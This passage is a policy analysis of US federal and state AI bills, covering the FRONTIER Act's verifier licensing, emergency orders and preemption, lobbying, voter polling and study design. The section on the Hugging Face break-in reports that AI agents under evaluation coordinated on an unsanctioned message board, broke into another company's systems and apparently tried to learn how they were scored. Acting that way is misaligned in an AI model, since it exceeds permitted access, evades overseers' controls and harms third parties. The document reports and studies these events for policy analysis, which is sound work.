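The bill's rules on independence are stricter for IVOs than for auditors. An auditor and a developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. An IVO must also show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. But the developer chooses its own IVO, and an IVO that depends on a few very large customers has a reason not to upset them. The bill counters this incentive by requiring the under secretary to revoke an IVO's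 license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Under the FRONTIER Act, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt them. California's SB 813 originally offered legal protection to developers that obtained certification, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the certifiers.

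The largest developers might not have to hire an IVO for years. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by the end of June. If the first license followed six months later, developers would have had until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not have arrived until mid-2029. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so a slow or underfunded office could delay the requirement indefinitely.

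### Near misses and emergency orders

The July bill closes the gap for stolen weights in the California and New York laws by counting any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. Any loss of control also counts. The earlier example, in which a model broke into another firm's computers on its own, would probably have to be reported within 72 hours, though the bill does not define loss of control.

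The definition excludes most near misses. A developer does not have to report an attempted theft of model weights if its security team stops the thief just in time. It also does not have to report a safeguard failure that an employee happens to notice in time, unless the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator might want to hear about these events because they could reveal weaknesses before they cause harm.

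The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in response to imminent dangers. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law includes this power. A provisional order can take effect without warning if there is no time to give one. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, but the secretary can follow it with a 90-day order and renew that with new findings. Courts cannot review the provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims.

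Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for ten years. The ordinary penalty is $1 million a day, which is still high by state standards. At that rate, a company that published a required report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

The same section also protects developers from the government, because it would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Someone worried about catastrophe can support the section because it creates an emergency power, and a company can support it because officials could not use other powers for the same purpose.

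### Narrower preemption, but no expiry date

Preemption was the most disputed part of the June draft, which would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. An accompanying document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn existing minimum standards into the maximum allowed. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

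The July bill covers fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits of how they manage that risk, or incident reports. California's training data law would probably survive. States could also keep AI-specific laws protecting children, which the White House's March recommendations had not clearly allowed.

The override is narrower, but it no longer has a three-year limit, so it would be permanent unless Congress changed it. It also appears to cover laws already in force, despite the word "new". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' own summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law among those the bill would displace.

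The override also covers more than the federal duties that would replace state law. It applies to developers of any AI model, including those too small for the bill's own requirements. States could no longer require reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and the federal definition of a critical incident does not include such failures, so neither the states nor the federal government would require reports of near misses.

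Trahan's office offered state attorneys general a role in enforcement instead. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) calls this "cooperative federalism", with one standard and several enforcers, so that the federal government is not "a single point of failure". The July bill keeps the idea by letting attorneys general who opt in receive companies' confidential incident reports and sue for penalties. That would help if federal officials neglected the law, but it would not let a state correct a weakness in the standard.

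### One bill, several reasons

When Obernolte released the June draft, he said it would promote innovation, protect Americans from "emerging risks" and keep the United States in the lead. Trahan described threats to national security, safety and the workforce. In July, Obernolte named "catastrophic risk" but still promised clear rules for developers and continued leadership in AI, according to the copy of the announcement published by Capitol Releases. The bill no longer had a workforce section by then, so jobs were less relevant to it.

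The sponsors gave different reasons for different parts of the bill. In its announcement, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office defended the spending threshold as a way to spare "smaller innovators" from red tape. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised uniform standards in the same announcement as better than a patchwork of 50 state regimes. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a recent incident in which AI escaped its controls, along with the need to be transparent and stay ahead of adversaries.

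The IVO duty attracted the widest range of arguments. Its stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, but Trahan's office also argued that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same innovative methods as AI companies. In reactions that Trahan collected and Capitol Releases reproduced, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, praised a competitive market of verifiers. Another group said the bill would protect Americans while preserving the country's leadership.

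The bill is therefore hard to classify under a single frame. Competitiveness was part of Obernolte's case in both June and July, so it cannot explain why the reporting deadline became much shorter but the whistleblower protections were removed. The new emphasis on catastrophe fits the shorter deadline, but it poorly explains the removal of protections for the employees most likely to notice a danger. The sponsors may simply have wanted a shorter bill with fewer opponents.

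### The Senate changes its argument

By September 2026, Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium in 2025, was writing a bill on catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

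The draft would still override state AI laws. Cruz had defended that goal in 2025 by citing the race with China, and in 2026 he wrote publicly about biological and nuclear threats. He seems to have changed his argument and kept his aim, as the chemicals lobbyist in Baumgartner and Mahoney's study did. But the proposal changed too, since the 2026 draft, unlike the moratorium, would put a binding duty on developers.

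Duties of care with a similar legal form can protect different people, depending on the problem they address. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Blackburn's office describes a duty for developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm could breach that duty, but it would probably not breach the Senate negotiators' duty, which concerns catastrophes.

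The negotiators had not settled who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers and government experts to verify and test them together. In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, told senators that the government, not the companies, must set binding standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. They used the catastrophe frame in its strongest form, warning of "plausibly existential risks to humanity". The Senate negotiators also used this frame, but they disagreed with the signatories about preemption.

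### How far the bills have got

The FRONTIER Act left out the provision that had made the most formal progress by summer, which would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and funding a center does not by itself require any company to submit a model for testing.

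The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to that committee and to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. One of its sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill that month, in a meeting called a markup. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he also wanted to add rules on containing models.

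In the Senate, Cruz canceled a markup that the Commerce Committee had planned to hold before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He said in September that the committee might hold one later that month, but the negotiators had not published a text by 14 September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic risks on 7 October. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

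Two more proposals appeared on 19 November. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan had published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. Until she publishes that text, the July wording on IVOs' independence, near misses, corrective action and state law is the only version a committee could amend.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". She does not mention China or American leadership, though Beyer hopes for "responsible AI innovation". The outline shares much of the FRONTIER Act's structure, including safety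 frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers, but Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy also wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Both plans have sponsors from both parties, so neither party membership nor concern about catastrophe determines a member's position on preemption.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer get hearings and committee votes. It may also help them defend the states' powers, given how quickly the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the June draft. But the White House has been asking Congress to override state AI laws, so even if a bill that leaves those laws alone becomes easier to pass in 2027, Trump may veto it.

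## Do lobbying, party control and public incidents explain the outcomes better?

Members of Congress who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree about overriding state laws, so framing cannot be the only influence on their bills. Lobbying, party control, veto points or public incidents might explain more, and each implies outcomes that framing does not.

### What companies ask for

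If lobbying determines which provisions survive, amendments should match the requests of organized opponents, and companies should fight costly duties however legislators justify them. The same duty should survive more often under some justifications than others if framing determines the outcome.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces a match between opponents' objections and later amendments in a California bill on disclosing the data used to train AI models. Early opponents doubted that disclosure was technically feasible, called key definitions vague and said the bill protected trade secrets poorly. Committee members then narrowed the definition of AI and let developers publish "a high-level summary" of their data instead of "a description". Later opponents complained that the bill still covered too many systems, and the Senate limited it to generative AI, which produces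 text, images and other content. The bill kept its name and purpose.

Companies used a similar approach on California's consumer privacy law. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), industry groups tried to soften the bill's strictest provisions and add favorable definitions instead of blocking it. Large companies could also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller competitors.

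Companies have objected to AI bills under every frame. Insurers fought Colorado's bias tests, business groups fought California's limits on automated management, and 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047, San Francisco Public Press reported. Anthropic accepted the catastrophe frame but still asked for weaker duties. OpenAI supported California's audit laws, which do not require any developer to hire an auditor. This suggests that companies mostly oppose costly duties and tolerate alarming descriptions of AI.

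Lobbying does not explain every cut. Illinois legislators weakened their 2019 notice duty although few outsiders took an interest in the bill. In Brussels, chief executives asked for a pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but legislators delayed only those for high-risk systems.

We can learn less from spending figures than from the amendments. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. These company totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI and don't show which side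 a company took. For example, Anthropic, which had backed SB 53, spent more than OpenAI, which had asked Newsom for an exemption.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to such committees and related groups by late September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future, the best-known industry network, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reports.

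The political committee Leading the Future chooses candidates by their position on state regulation more than by party. It backs Republicans and Democrats who oppose a patchwork of state AI rules, according to Fox News. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such committees aim to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, became the main test case for political spending on AI when he ran for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while committees that favor AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect. Because the side that spent more than twice as much lost, this race is poor evidence that AI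 money decides elections.

The campaign also came too late to explain the changes to the RAISE Act, since Bores had agreed to drop the release ban six months before the primary. The prospect of one could have mattered earlier, because Leading the Future was already raising money while Hochul negotiated her amendments. But her veto power gave the sponsors a more immediate reason to compromise.

Election spending may influence legislators who never face it themselves. One observer interviewed in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) thought the committees spending the money mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If the message worked, legislators would leave strict provisions out of their bills, and the omission would not appear in any record of amendments.

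The 2027 legislative sessions could test whether the industry's election spending deters legislators. The industry has concentrated its spending on state elections in eight states, including California, Illinois and Texas, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). If the spending is a deterrent, sponsors' proposals for audits and release restrictions should decline in those states relative to other states. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that the spending has made AI a more visible issue for voters, which may instead encourage such proposals.

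### Party control and veto points

Party control predicts whether states pass AI laws better than it predicts which provisions are removed before passage. Parinandi and colleagues found that states with a Democratic governor and legislature were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, although the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Those states were not clearly more likely to introduce AI bills, and the governor's party alone made no detectable difference to adoption.

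Under Democratic control, California dropped an audit duty, Colorado dropped a set of anti-discrimination duties and New York dropped a release ban. Republican-controlled Idaho had earlier dropped its bias test. A theory based on party would have to explain why Democrats removed duties that other Democrats had proposed.

Governors' power to stop bills explains these cases better than framing does. Newsom, Hochul and Polis all pressed for lighter duties in bills that sponsors had framed around catastrophe, jobs or bias. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7, and about a year after each veto he signed a less demanding bill on the same subject. We would expect this pattern across different frames, because anyone who can block a bill can demand concessions however its sponsors describe the problem.

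Governors also have economic reasons to want lighter duties. San Francisco Public Press cites an estimate by the Little Hoover Commission, a California government watchdog, that AI could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030. A governor who expects to be blamed for losing some of that growth may ask for changes even if no one lobbies for them.

Private committee decisions give legislators another chance to cut provisions without taking responsibility. The Assembly's appropriations committee, for example, was handling SB 53 alongside 260 other bills in the weeks before the audit duty was removed.

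Cost to the state could explain why a Senate committee held AB 1405, the auditor registration bill, at the same time as SB 53's audits were deleted. It explains the deletion less well, since developers would have hired the auditors. The private process may have let legislators make a policy change without defending it in an open hearing.

Still, legislators cut provisions in public too. Idaho's House deleted the bias test on the floor, and California legislators removed workers' right to sue from SB 947 between two committee hearings. Private decisions also tend to come late, when sponsors are most anxious to save their bills. To show that secrecy itself matters, a researcher would need to compare provisions decided in private with similar ones decided in public at a similarly late stage.

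### The Hugging Face break-in

In September 2025, Scott Wiener told a hearing on SB 53 that if "something goes badly awry, there will be a strong reaction" that could stifle innovation. An incident involving OpenAI's agents tested that prediction ten months later.

In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Public alarm grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

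If incidents drive legislation, new duties should appear after the break-in and address what went wrong. The table compares the timing of the main proposals.

| Proposal | First made public | Timing | Connection with the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing before release (Hawley and Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Before | None |
| California's two laws on AI auditors | 2025 | Before | Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed them, but audits stayed voluntary |
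| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | Before | None |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Same month | One sponsor cited an AI that had escaped its controls; another later sought rules on containing models |
| Senate draft with power to block releases | September 2026 | After | Possible, but talks may have begun earlier |
| SAFE AI Act outline | November 2026 | After | Jacobs complained of models breaking out of test environments |

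Most of the remedies predated the failure at OpenAI, including compulsory testing, New York's release ban and the audits in the June draft. Suhas Subramanyam made the clearest new request, for containment rules that directly addressed the failure.

The break-in may have changed who supported strong powers more than it changed which powers were available. Cruz's move from a moratorium to a bill with powers to block releases is the clearest example. But Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed the Trump administration in April, so the break-in was at most one of several reasons.

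The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to tell which event prompted a provision. Its sponsors introduced the bill in July, the month of the break-in, and it included emergency orders and a duty to report any loss of control. They may have added these provisions in response to the break-in or written them earlier, in the weeks after Mythos. Dated drafts from June and early July would help settle this.

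Incidents can also lead to enforcement instead of legislation. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike a new audit mandate, a lawsuit does not need legislators' votes. None of the federal proposals in the table had become law by late November.

Companies responded to the same events. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a spike in federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Meta's spending hardly changed, at $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), so the increase must have come from other companies. An incident can therefore strengthen both demand for a provision and opposition to it at the same time.

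An earlier surge of public concern did not save the audit duty in SB 53. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Legislators deleted the audit duty the week August ended. The stories concerned children and mental health, while the audits concerned mass harm, so more attention to AI in general may do little to protect a provision aimed at a different danger.

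### What voters support

Voters mostly favor safety rules, whatever use of AI they have in mind. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies that varied randomly in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

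Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that prioritized safety than one that prioritized innovation. The preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For the workplace, however, respondents did not clearly prefer government authority to company self-regulation. Framing AI as a jobs issue might therefore win support for safety but not for government inspection.

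Richer, better-educated people in managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety. Legislators often come from this group, which might help explain why arguments about innovation do better in legislatures than in polls, but the study did not survey legislators.

Warnings about China also seem less persuasive to voters than to members of Congress. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that in February 2026 voters consistently chose AI rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions. The questions differed in both policy and wording, so this range does not measure the effect of framing.

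In the same poll, support for banning a local data center was 57 percent when the alternative was one built without AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards, although the wording of the ban was identical. Voters' support for a provision may depend heavily on what they think will happen without it, and both sponsors and opponents can try to influence that expectation.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of framing more directly. They randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and the economy, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

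But all three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation slightly and by similar amounts. The frames changed how people saw the problem more than which remedy they wanted. They also did not increase political action. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and although 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign one, only about 3 percent did.

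Making the threat sound more urgent may not help either. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told people that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest.

### Does talk of catastrophe hide other harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from bias, job losses and other present harms. If they are right, framing AI as a potential catastrophe could make audit requirements for frontier models more likely to survive and anti-discrimination duties less likely to.

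In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risks from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, or read no headlines. The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

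One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence about individuals, but a legislature can be distracted even if its members are not. A committee has limited hearing time, so spending a week on biological weapons leaves less time for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and treats the effect on institutions' agendas as an open question. California's record is somewhat reassuring, since Newsom signed laws on catastrophic risk, companion chatbots and automated management within about a year.

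Catastrophe may also be a weak theme for campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy groups and research organizations, asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least motivating of 18 messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which laws such as SB 53 use as part of their definition of catastrophe, did somewhat better than existential ones. The method ranks messages against each other, so a low-ranked message could still have an effect.

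The break-in gave campaigners a way to combine these themes. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservatives and liberals held within weeks of the break-in. The most successful story began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. The study had no comparison group, but it shows how an incident can become part of a frame rather than a separate explanation for which provisions survive.

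### When lobbying works through a frame

Lobbyists can change a provision by changing how legislators see the problem. For example, a company that persuades a senator to worry about China, and so to oppose an audit, has used both lobbying and framing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how major AI companies adopted national security language in their submissions on the federal government's AI Action Plan. It calls the resulting argument against regulation "nearly irresistible", but that is hard to accept because the Senate rejected the moratorium.

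An example shows how this can mislead researchers. Suppose companies lobby against half of all audit provisions. Lobbying directly raises the chance of deletion by 20 percentage points, and a dominant competitiveness frame raises it by another 10. The frame dominates 75 percent of the debates with lobbying and 25 percent of those without it.

A researcher who ignores lobbying and compares debates with and without the frame would find a gap of:

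10 + (0.75 − 0.25) × 20 = 20 points

That is twice the frame's real effect. A researcher who ignores the frame and compares debates with and without lobbying would find:

20 + (0.75 − 0.25) × 10 = 25 points

Five of those points come from lobbying that worked through the frame, so calling the whole effect "lobbying, not framing" would also be wrong.

### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would follow individual provisions through each stage of a legislature and record whether they survived. It could estimate a model of this form:

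log-odds of survival = a + b₁(frame) + b₂(cost) + b₃(opposition) + b₄(party control) + b₅(private stage) + b₆(recent incident)

Each *b* measures how one factor is related to survival when the others stay the same. Copied bills would provide the best comparisons, because researchers could look for nearly identical duties that sponsors in different states justified differently.

Separate teams should code the frame and the outcome. A third team could estimate what each duty would cost companies, using a copy of the bill without its findings so that alarming language does not influence the estimate. Researchers would also need dated letters from lobbyists to check whether an objection or a new frame came before the amendment.

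The study would have to be large. Suppose 50 percent of provisions survive under one frame and 40 percent under another. A standard approximation for the number needed under each frame is:

16 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 396 provisions

Provisions in the same bill often survive or fail together, so they provide less information than independent cases. With five provisions per bill and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of provisions needed in each frame rises by a factor of 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2, to about 870, or roughly 350 bills across the two frames. Existing collections contain enough bills in total, but many of those bills have no audit, test or reporting duty.

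An experiment could separate causes that usually occur together. Researchers could show legislative staff short descriptions of bills and randomly vary the frame, the duty, the opponents and the governor's position, much as Lundgren and Tallberg varied policies for the public. This would test whether a frame still matters when staff know that a large employer opposes the bill. However, the choices would be hypothetical, and few offices might reply.

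Neither method would identify who asked for a deletion in a private meeting. Researchers would have to interview participants while legislators were still considering the bill, because memories fade quickly. On 17 September 2025, less than two weeks after the last major amendments to SB 53, Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details.
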